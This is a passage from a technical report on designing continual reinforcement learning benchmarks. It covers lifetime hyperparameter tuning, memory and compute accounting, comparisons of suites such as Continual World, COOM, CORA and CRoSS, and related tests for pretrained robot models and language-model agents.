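Tuning an agent's settings on the full sequence leaks information about future tasks into the agent. Suppose the collecting agent switches between B and B-reversed every 1,000 episodes for 10,000 episodes, and a tester runs 50 combinations of settings through all ten blocks. The best combination may have a buffer small enough to lose the old rewards soon after each switch and enough exploration to discover the new ones. The tester has then fitted the settings to the schedule, even though the agent is never told what the schedule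 is.

Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that tuning over an agent's whole lifetime is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning. They report that all algorithms then perform about equally well, so the test cannot identify those suited to continual learning. When tuning covers only part of the lifetime, recent continual learning algorithms outperform the standard ones. They offer lifetime tuning as an explanation for the field's mixed progress.

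The first version of the paper, *Position* (2024), describes a procedure called k-percent evaluation. The researcher runs every combination of settings for only the first k percent of the lifetime, then runs the full lifetime with the best combination fixed. For a DQN agent on a changing version of the simple game Catch, the ranges listed in the paper allow 960 combinations, or 9,600 runs with ten seeds each. The method also saves computing, since at 1 percent of a lifetime each, these runs take as much computing as 96 full lifetimes.

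Agents tuned on a small first part of the run learned faster at first and then got worse. Tuning on short runs favors fast learning, so the procedure chose aggressive settings. On Catch, it chose a learning rate of 0.001, ten times the default. Two of the three methods for choosing settings also set exploration to 0.01 instead of 0.1, while the third, which picks the settings with the best worst-case result across seeds, kept it at 0.1.

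Methods designed for continual learning reduced the collapse, but the best method differed from test to test. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, did consistently well in a pole-balancing task without episodes, but worse than the other methods on Catch and in JellyBeanWorld. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values worked best in JellyBeanWorld, but made a four-legged robot perform worse when its task changed from walking to running. So the results support the claim that limited tuning reveals differences between algorithms, but they don't identify a method that is generally good at continual learning.

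Part of the collapse may come from the values included in the sweep. For the four-legged robot, the sweep left out the default learning rate and included no replay buffer larger than 10,000 steps, although the default was 1 million. The procedure therefore could not have chosen the default settings, even if they had performed best in the short run.

The choice of k matters too. In JellyBeanWorld, one method improved as the tuning period grew from 1 to 20 percent of the lifetime, while layer normalisation got worse. The 20 percent period lasted 300,000 steps, so it includes a swap if the rewards swap every 150,000 steps, as they do in Anand and Precup's version. For the permanent and transient method, the options for the interval between reductions of the transient estimate even included 150,000. A tester should therefore report results for several values of k and state how many changes each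 tuning period contains.

One objection is that some developers can simulate a robot's whole working life and may reasonably tune their agents on that simulation. But Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in a later paper also titled *Position*, identify four sources of change after deployment and argue that the best deployed agents never stop adapting, which gives reason to doubt that such simulations are enough.

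For a planned curriculum, a good compromise is to tune on one set of variants and orders and test on another. The agent's settings can then suit change in general without being fitted to the particular changes in the test. Every control should get as many tuning runs as the new method, or the comparison will partly reflect differences in tuning effort. The final scores have to come from new runs. If 20 combinations of settings are equally good and each tuning score has a standard error of 1 point, the best of the 20 will look almost 2 points better than it is, on average.

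### Counting memory, model growth and compute

Wołczyk and colleagues point out that an agent with unlimited resources could avoid most forgetting by storing and rehearsing all its experience. A retention score therefore means little unless the report also states the resources the agent used. In Denker and Gepperth's reaching test, the same algorithm achieved about 11, 23 and 39 percent accuracy with buffers of 5,000, 10,000 and 50,000 steps.

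Bytes are the fairest unit for memory because they let a tester compare stored experience with stored networks. In Continual World, an observation has 12 numbers and an action has four. A stored step needs two observations, an action and a reward, or 29 numbers, so a million steps take about 116 megabytes at four bytes per number. The shared part of the policy network has about 200,000 weights, or 0.8 megabytes. Keeping a copy for each of the 20 tasks would take about 16 megabytes, much less than a buffer of that size. The gap is wider with colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, since a million of them take about 12 gigabytes.

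A method that adds a network for every variant also needs to be compared with larger baselines. The tester can give the plain agent one network as large as all the growing agent's networks combined at the end of the sequence, and give a replay agent a buffer that takes up the same amount of memory. If the growing agent still performs better, its size alone does not explain the result.

Baker and colleagues propose a measure of computing called CostOverhead:

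CostOverhead = (time per learning experience in a full lifetime) / (time per learning experience for a single-task expert)

If a lifetime of 3,600 learning episodes takes 18,000 seconds and an expert's 900 episodes take 2,700, the times per episode are 5 and 3 seconds and the overhead is 1.67. For early versions of the DARPA programme's systems, the overhead ranged from 1.27 to 2.53. The range looks wider if one counts only the added time, because the system with the lowest overhead added 27 percent to the expert's time per experience and the one with the highest added 153 percent, almost six times as much. Baker and colleagues found the range of overheads remarkably narrow for such different environments and algorithms.

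They call it a crude measure, and simple examples illustrate two of the limitations they list. First, it counts evaluation time as well as learning time. Suppose that the agent and the expert both need 3 seconds per learning episode, but the lifetime also includes 2,600 evaluation episodes of 2 seconds each. The total is 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 seconds per learning episode, so the overhead is 1.48 even though the agent learns as fast as the expert. Second, it includes the simulator's time. If the simulator needs 2 seconds per episode, the expert's own computing 0.5 seconds and the lifelong agent's 1 second, the overhead is only 3 / 2.5 = 1.2, even though the agent's computing takes twice as long as the expert's. Slow simulators may therefore be one reason why the range was so narrow.

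A tester can avoid both problems by timing only the agent's own computing during learning blocks, on the same hardware for every agent. CostOverhead also ignores performance, so two equally slow methods get the same figure even if one forgets nothing and the other forgets everything. To account for both computing time and performance, a tester can give the plain agent as much computing as the protected one, for example by letting it make more updates per step, and then compare their scores.

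## Choosing a published benchmark or building one

Several research groups have published complete curricula, with code, baseline agents and scores. A designer who uses one saves the work of building variants and can compare a new agent with agents that others have already tested. The main drawback is that someone else has chosen what changes between the tasks.

Published suites for reinforcement learning agents differ in their tasks. Wołczyk and colleagues built Continual World from robot-arm tasks, and Powers and colleagues put video games and household tasks into CORA. Tomilin, Fang and colleagues (2023) built COOM from small games that run on the engine of Doom, a first-person shooter. CRoSS, which Denker and Gepperth released in February 2026, simulates a wheeled robot and a robot arm. This report marks results from before 2025 as history because they compare older methods, and newer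 agents may do better.

| | Continual World (2021) | CORA (2021) | COOM (2023) | CRoSS (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 robot-arm tasks | 6 Atari games, 6 Procgen games, 15 MiniHack tasks, 4 household sequences | 8 small Doom games, or 8 versions of one | 150 line-following tasks, 125 pushing tasks, 10 and 8 arm-reaching tasks |
| What changes between tasks | rewards and objects, and with them the dynamics | nearly everything in the games, mainly one thing in three household sequences | mainly observations, or else rewards, observations and dynamics together | one of four tracks or objects, or the arm's target |
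| Order and repeats | fixed, once or twice through | fixed, five times through for Atari and Procgen | fixed (random order optional), once or twice through | once through |
| Experience per visit | 1 million steps | 50 million frames (Atari), 5 million (Procgen) | 200,000 steps | up to 9,000 steps (wheeled robot), 5,000 or 20,000 (arm) |
| Task identity | given | usually visible in the image, with a goal image in household tasks | given | visible in the observation |
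| Computing | about 100 hours on 8 processor cores for 20 tasks | weeks for Atari, days for Procgen | up to 7,000 game frames a second on one graphics card | about 30 hours for the pushing tasks |
| Main result | history: many methods forget little but transfer poorly | history: a replay method, CLEAR, did best on Atari and some Procgen games | history: average performance of 0.74 for the best method and 0.40 for plain training | current: plain learners lose nearly all their skill on the first task |

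### Continual World

Continual World takes its tasks from Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for one simulated arm. Wołczyk and colleagues kept ten that were neither too easy nor too hard to learn in a million steps, including hammering, closing a tap, pulling with a stick and placing an object on a shelf. They used their transfer matrix to order the tasks so that the amount of transfer varies widely along the sequence. The main test, CW20, goes through the ten tasks twice. CW10 goes through them once, and several three-task sequences allow quicker experiments. Wołczyk and colleagues reached the same conclusions with another order and with a 30-task sequence.

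Each observation has 12 numbers that give the positions of the gripper and the relevant objects, and each action has four that control the arm's movement and the gripper. The format is the same in every task, but the numbers may describe a hammer in one task and a window handle in the next. Switching tasks therefore changes the rewards, the meaning of the observations and the way objects respond, all at once.

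An agent cannot tell which task it faces from the 12 numbers it observes, so the benchmark gives each task its own output head. If a designer removes the heads, agents without memory will probably fail because they can't identify the task, although an agent with memory, such as 3RL, can do well.

### Transfer against forgetting

Wołczyk and colleagues designed the benchmark around forward transfer because they think the field has concentrated too much on forgetting. They also expect transfer to reduce the amount of data that deep reinforcement learning needs, which they regard as one of its greatest weaknesses. In their tests, many methods dealt fairly well with forgetting but struggled to transfer more than simple baselines did, which fits the earlier point that restricting changes to the network also slows new learning.

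Even a good learner could not show much transfer on earlier tests, many of which shuffled the pixels of handwritten digits or strung together Atari games with little in common.

The argument is strongest for an agent that will meet many new tasks and can practise old ones again. It is weaker for a robot that must keep a rarely used emergency skill, because fast relearning doesn't help if the robot fails the first time it needs the skill.

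COOM's results support the complaint about protective methods, but they also show what goes wrong if transfer is the only score. The table gives averages over five sequences, with ten runs of each:

| Method | Average performance | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| ClonEx-SAC, which rehearses stored behaviour | 0.73 | −0.01 | 0.06 |
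| L2, which penalises any change to the weights | 0.64 | −0.02 | −0.23 |
| elastic weight consolidation | 0.56 | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| plain continued training | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

Elastic weight consolidation forgot nothing but learned new tasks much more slowly than a fresh agent, as Wołczyk and colleagues would predict. Plain training had the best forward transfer of the eight methods that ran on every sequence, so a designer who ranked them by transfer alone would put it first, even though it forgot about half of what it learned. PackNet came close to plain training on transfer and forgot almost nothing, so good transfer and low forgetting do not have to conflict for an agent that knows which task it faces.

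These averages cannot safely be compared directly with Continual World's. COOM's printed formula averages performance over the whole run, including the time before the agent has met a task. Under that formula, an agent that mastered each of eight games instantly, never forgot any, and scored zero on games it had not yet met would get only 0.56. But ClonEx-SAC scored 0.89 on the eight different games, which suggests that the published numbers are final scores.

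### COOM

COOM has two main kinds of sequence. In the cross-domain sequences, the agent always plays Run and Gun, finding and shooting enemies on the same map. The tasks differ in their wall and floor textures, the size, shape and type of the enemies, the height of the agent's view, and the obstacles that block its way. The cross-objective sequences use eight different games, some of which need opposite behaviour. The agent hunts enemies in Run and Gun but hides from them in Hide and Seek. In Floor is Lava it does best on a safe platform, while several other games reward constant movement.

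Every game offers the same 12 combinations of commands, so one network can play them all, but the effect of one command varies between games. It makes the agent jump in Pitfall, attack in Chainsaw and run faster in Health Gathering. Switching games therefore changes the dynamics as well as the goal and the visuals.

The cross-domain sequences come closer to a controlled test, but they change more than the observations. Obstacles change where the agent can go, and a smaller enemy looks different but is probably also harder to hit.

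The scores on such a sequence cannot show whether shared goals, similar pictures or similar controls caused the differences in transfer. PackNet's forward transfer was 0.40 on the four-task cross-domain sequence and −0.24 on the four-task cross-objective one, so changing the goals seems to have destroyed the transfer. But it was 0.25 on the eight-game cross-objective sequence, which ends with the same four games as the four-task one. Putting four other games first, and counting transfer to them, was enough to reverse the sign.

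The ranking of the methods was much more stable. Of the eight that ran on all five sequences, PackNet and ClonEx-SAC were the top two on each. COOM is therefore useful for choosing between methods, even though it seldom shows which change caused the harm.

A fifth sequence contains harder versions of the eight games. In Floor is Lava, for example, safe platforms cover 5 percent of the floor instead of 30 percent. PackNet had the highest average performance, 0.20, while plain training scored 0.02. The forgetting scores on this sequence are all 0.16 or lower, but they are weak evidence that the agents retain skills, because the agents had learned little that they could forget.

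Testing can also take more steps than training. Tomilin and colleagues test the agent on every task for ten episodes after every 1,000 training steps. The games limit an episode to 1,000 or 2,500 steps, so one round of tests on all eight tasks could take 170,000 steps. A designer with a small compute budget should test less often and report the interval.

### CORA

The four parts of CORA serve different purposes. Powers and colleagues reused the Atari sequence from Schwarz and colleagues so that new results could be compared with old ones. Atari games are deterministic, so the agent is tested on exactly what it practised.

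Procgen games generate their levels at random. The agent trains on 200 levels and is tested on levels from the full range, so the tests also measure how well it generalises. In MiniHack, a set of small dungeon tasks, the agent trains on an easy version of each task and is tested on a harder one. A low score on either set of tasks may mean the agent forgot the task or never learned to generalise. A designer can separate these two causes by adding a test on the levels the agent trained on. The MiniHack tasks also share graphics, so they are harder for an agent to tell apart than Atari or Procgen games.

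Procgen takes much less computing than Atari. Six games, with five visits to each and 5 million frames per visit, take 150 million frames (the paper gives 125 million), a tenth of the Atari total. Powers and colleagues report that their experiments ran nine times faster on Procgen than on Atari, seven times faster on MiniHack and twice as fast on the household tasks.

CHORES, the set of household tasks, has the most controlled design in the package. One sequence changes the room, another the type of task, and a third the object the agent handles. A fourth combines these variations and tests the agent on situations it has not practised. An image of the next subgoal shows the agent what to do.

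This design could show which kind of change does the most harm, but two things limit it. When the agent chooses to slice or put down an object, the software picks the correct object for it, so the sequence that varies the object lacks part of the difficulty a new object would normally bring. More seriously, the agents barely learned these tasks, so they had little skill to lose when something changed.

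### CRoSS

CRoSS is built for long sequences of simple tasks. In its line-following benchmark, a wheeled robot drives along a track of three coloured lines. It earns reward for following the edge of the middle line and for lighting the correct one of six lamps. The correct lamp depends on the colours and the robot's position along the track. The pushing benchmark described earlier has 150 objects, which combine five shapes, five colours and six symbols. An object's combination determines whether the robot should push it.

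Each task contains four tracks or four objects, and the next task replaces only one of them. The right response to an old object never changes, so the sequence is what we earlier called virtual drift, spread over many small steps. One policy could in principle solve the whole sequence without a task label.

Denker and Gepperth trained a DQN on these sequences with a replay buffer of 15,000 steps and tested it repeatedly on the first task. Its average reward per step in line following changed as follows, over three runs:

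| Tasks learned so far | Camera image | Simplified input and actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.59 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| 70 | −0.21 | 0.33 |
| 150 | −0.54 | −0.32 |

By the fifth task, training no longer included any of the first task's tracks, yet the agent had lost little performance. The replay buffer may partly explain this, because it could still hold recent experience from the last of those tracks. Most of the loss came later, so a test with five or ten tasks, the length of many published sequences, would have missed it.

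In the simplified version, the agent receives the relevant facts in a clean code and chooses only the lamp, while a fixed controller steers. The agent still lost its skill by the end, so poor vision and difficult steering cannot be the whole cause. Testing possible causes this way is a good use of variants within a benchmark, but the evidence covers only the first task, and the result might have been different for a later one.

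In the arm benchmarks, only the goal changes between tasks. In the reaching test described earlier, the agent can see each target's position, so a new target changes neither the dynamics nor the format of the observations. In a harder version with eight targets, the agent sets the arm's seven joints one at a time. Its final reward on the first target was 1.0 just after learning it and 0.02 after learning the eighth. Both benchmarks have a version without simulated physics that runs about a hundred times faster.

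Denker and Gepperth tested only standard learners on CRoSS and left a comparison of continual learning methods to future work. Their results are evidence that its tasks cause forgetting, but CRoSS lacks the ranking of methods that makes Continual World and COOM convenient.

### Are the criticisms of the older suites fair?

Denker and Gepperth argue that existing robot suites have few distinct tasks, support few sensors and are hard to install. The criticism about the number of tasks is fair, since Continual World has ten and CRoSS has hundreds. They also criticise Continual World for using short lists of numbers as observations. Wołczyk and colleagues had already listed this as a limitation, which they accepted to reduce the computation needed.

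Two other criticisms don't hold up. Continual World does have a real physics engine, although Denker and Gepperth write that it doesn't. Its tasks come from Meta-World, which runs on the physics engine MuJoCo, as Wołczyk and colleagues state. Denker and Gepperth also argue that the tasks hardly require learning, because standard formulas (inverse kinematics) can calculate the joint angles that put the hand in a given place. But those formulas don't determine how to swing a hammer or pull an object with a stick. This criticism better fits CRoSS's own reaching tasks, which borrow names such as "hammer" and "push wall" from Continual World but only require the arm to reach a point.

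One objection to Atari is that each game is so hard on its own that a tester can't separate the difficulty of a game from the difficulty of learning several in a row. Comparing agents with single-task experts partly solves this problem, but easier tasks still have an advantage because all agents learn them, so the scores mostly reflect what happens afterwards.

### What pretraining changes

All four benchmark suites were designed for agents that start with an untrained network. Many robot researchers now start from large pretrained models, which changes how serious a problem forgetting is. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (March 2026) studied models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. It tested them on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks divided into four suites. Three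 of these each vary mainly one thing (the layout, the objects or the goal), and the fourth mixes longer tasks. The models learned ten tasks in turn within each suite.

The models learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. While training on a new task, they also replayed a fixed sample of the data from every earlier task. With 20 percent of the old data stored, the pretrained model GR00T N1.5 succeeded on 92 percent of attempts, and its success on earlier tasks fell by about 3 percentage points on average. A second pretrained model, Pi0, succeeded on 77 percent, with no average drop on earlier tasks. Three small policies without pretraining succeeded on 51 to 70 percent, and their success on earlier tasks fell by 13 to 25 points.

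With 2 percent of the old data, the pretrained models lost 10 to 20 points and the small ones lost 40 to 50. With 0.2 percent, all of them forgot nearly everything. Even the pretrained models needed replay. Without it, they lost 56 to 76 points on the two suites where the study tried this, and elastic weight consolidation hardly helped. The earlier *Simple Recipe Works* found little forgetting in pretrained robot models that had no protection against it, so the need for replay may depend on how the models are trained.

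A pretrained model also differs from a small policy in size and design. To isolate pretraining, the study trained the same Pi0 network from three starting points, again with 20 percent of the old data. The table gives averages over three suites, with the small BC-Transformer policy for comparison:

| Starting point | Success rate | Average later loss |
|---|---|---|
| pretrained on images, text and robot data | 0.86 | −0.03 |
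| pretrained on images and text only | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| untrained | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| small policy, untrained | 0.68 | 0.19 |

The Pi0 network without pretraining forgot as little as the pretrained ones, so with this much replay the network's size or design was enough to prevent forgetting. Pretraining raised the success rate, but it reduced forgetting only when the store of old data was small. Robot data in the pretraining could have overlapped with the test tasks, but the model pretrained without robot data succeeded just as often, so overlap doesn't explain the gain.

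The study also found that a few steps of further training restored skills that seemed lost. A designer who tests a pretrained agent should therefore measure how fast it relearns a task, as well as how far its score fell. All the experiments used the same task order, so it is unclear how much the order matters for such models.

### The same design for language-model agents

Agents built on language models also face changing conditions, such as a new website layout, tools added by a company, or a new job that resembles an old one. Researchers have begun to test these agents with controlled task sequences. Most of the agents keep their network weights fixed and learn, if at all, by storing notes, procedures or instructions outside the model.

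**Changing the website.** *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tests agents that have already learned reusable procedures, or skills, for working on a website. It has 355 tasks on GitLab (software projects), Magento (online shops) and WordPress (publishing). Every version of a task has the same goal, people and objects, site functions and test for success.

Chen and colleagues then change the conditions in three ways. A contextual shift replaces the site with another version or theme, where menus and pages may be in different places. A perceptual shift alters the layout and the hidden labels that programs use to find buttons. An execution shift adds pop-up windows that block the agent's clicks until it deals with them. In POMDP terms, the perceptual shift mainly changes the observation model, the execution shift changes the dynamics, and the contextual shift can change both.

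The benchmark combines these into six conditions. The original site and the changed site each appear in three versions, one plain, one with the perceptual shift and one with the execution shift. The car and motorcycle test uses a similar grid. A manual check confirmed that every task has a solution in all six conditions.

All the shifts reduced success and raised the number of steps, and pop-ups hurt performance the most. Chen and colleagues conclude that the stored skills often remained relevant to the task, but the agent could not carry out the next step on the current page. Their remedy keeps the stored skills unchanged and re-ranks the agent's possible actions by whether they can work on that page. The benchmark therefore measures how well fixed skills transfer to new conditions. It does not train an agent on the new site and then retest it on the old one, so it can't measure forgetting.

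*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) changes the agent's harness, which consists of the tools it can call, the written procedures (skills) it can look up, and the other agents it can give work to. The benchmark turns 802 existing tasks into 17 sequences of three to six stages, with 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 specialist agents in total. Each sequence adds only one of these three kinds of equipment and removes nothing.

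The most commonly needed items arrive first. Each task joins the tests at the earliest stage where everything it needs is available, and then stays in them unchanged. For example, a task that needs two tools from stage 1 and one from stage 3 joins at stage 3. Later tasks therefore rely on rarer tools and may be harder, so comparing scores on new tasks between stages is risky. Comparing scores on the same old task before and after an expansion avoids this problem.

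In one mode of *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke and colleagues start a new agent at every stage, with no memory of earlier stages. The model and the task stay the same, so any loss on an old task must come from the larger harness. The worst losses were 5.3 percent with added tools, 4.0 percent with added skills and 34.7 percent with added specialist agents. According to Salesforce Research's project page, the 34.7 percent loss occurred on Agents' Last Exam, one of the benchmark's two task sources.

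These losses are relative to the earlier score, and the 34.7 percent loss starts from a very low base. The system passed only 4.2 percent of that collection's 63 test tasks, or two to three tasks. If the 34.7 percent is based on passes, the loss is one or two tasks. The paper's opening figure gives larger drops (12.1, 13.8 and 46.4 percent), so anyone quoting a number should say which summary it comes from.

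Ke and colleagues call the effect "harness-induced forgetting", although the agent has learned nothing in between that could overwrite an old skill. The problem is closer to choosing badly from a longer list. When a growing pool of specialists made an agent fail a task it had solved before, the agent had usually stopped calling a specialist it needed. More choice did not always hurt. Giving an agent the full catalogue of tools instead of only the required ones raised its pass rate on business tasks from 26.0 to 30.2 percent, but the agent used almost three times as much text.

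In the other mode, the model's weights stay fixed, but the agent carries something forward from stage to stage, such as a memory of past attempts, rewritten instructions or changes to the program code around the model. A memory method raised the pass rate on the business tasks from 30.2 to 38.6 percent, but most methods did no better than the plain agent on Agents' Last Exam. Methods that preserved performance on old tasks sometimes did worse on the new ones.

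To separate the effect of the harness's size from that of its growth, Ke and colleagues also ran a control in which an agent had the final set of specialists from the beginning. The pass rate rose from 18.5 to 20.3 percent, which they take as evidence that the changing sequence makes learning harder. The evidence is weak because the difference is smaller than the 2.5-point spread reported for the 18.5 percent figure. The results also may not hold for newer models. The main comparisons used GPT-5, a 2025 model, and in one test, systems on GPT-5 used almost none of the available skills, while one on GPT-5.5 used 82 percent.

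**Controlling how tasks are related.** Memory can only help if something in an earlier task is useful later. *AGENTCL*, a 2026 benchmark, has sequences in coding, online research and language reasoning where later tasks need partial solutions, evidence or methods from earlier ones. It also has "naive" sequences without this guarantee for comparison, and these did little to distinguish good memory designs from bad ones.

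Suppose an early task is to write a program that reads an unusual file format, and a later task needs that program as a component. An agent that remembers its solution should finish the later task faster than an agent with a poor memory, which has to start again. If the later task is unrelated, the two agents will score alike. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) warns that without shared structure in the sequence, a stronger model may do better on every task, so a high score is no evidence that it learned anything during the sequence. A useful control is the same agent with its memory emptied before each task, which corresponds to the reset agent in reinforcement learning.

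The agents in these tests learn by changing a memory, a prompt or a program, not by reinforcement learning during the sequence. The tester therefore has to freeze the memory and instructions as well as the weights during an evaluation block. By contrast, *CGL*, presented in 2026, uses reinforcement learning to keep updating the models behind agents that operate graphical interfaces, and it has to deal with catastrophic forgetting. The tests of weight changes described in earlier sections apply directly to such agents.

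### Reuse, modify or build

The choice follows from the hypothesis, and a designer can usually make it in five steps.

1. Decide whether the question is about learners or about a change. "Which of these methods copes best with a varied sequence?" needs a ranking, and a published suite is the best choice. "Does dim light make the agent forget?" needs control over one part of the POMDP.
2. Train single-task experts on two or three tasks from the candidate suite. If they barely learn, as on CHORES, the suite can't answer either kind of question for this agent.
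3. List every difference between neighbouring tasks, including changes to objects, camera and controls. If the hypothesis concerns the only difference, reuse the suite as it is.
4. If there are other differences, modify the suite by using one of its tasks as the base for single-change variants.
5. Build a new curriculum if the suite's settings don't allow such variants, or if most of its tasks would need changes. Start with three or four variants in a simple, configurable world, and run the controls before adding more.

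To rank agents against published results, a designer should keep the suite as published, with the same task order, number of steps, task labels and scoring formulas. Otherwise the old scores aren't comparable and the baselines have to be run again. Continual World suits tests of transfer on a small budget, COOM suits agents that learn from images and face conflicting goals, CRoSS suits long sequences, and LIBERO suits pretrained robot models. Using several suites gives a broader picture, but Meinert and colleagues point out that good results on separate tests don't show that one agent can combine all those abilities over a single lifetime.

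To test the dimming hypothesis on the collecting agent, the designer can modify L2Explorer, where one setting controls the light. It is a better base than CRLMaze, whose light sequence starts with a hard map. JellyBeanWorld already has a swap like the one between B and B-reversed, so the designer can reuse it. Continual World and COOM keep the same commands in every task, so the designer has to build a variant to test a hypothesis about losing the pick-up command.
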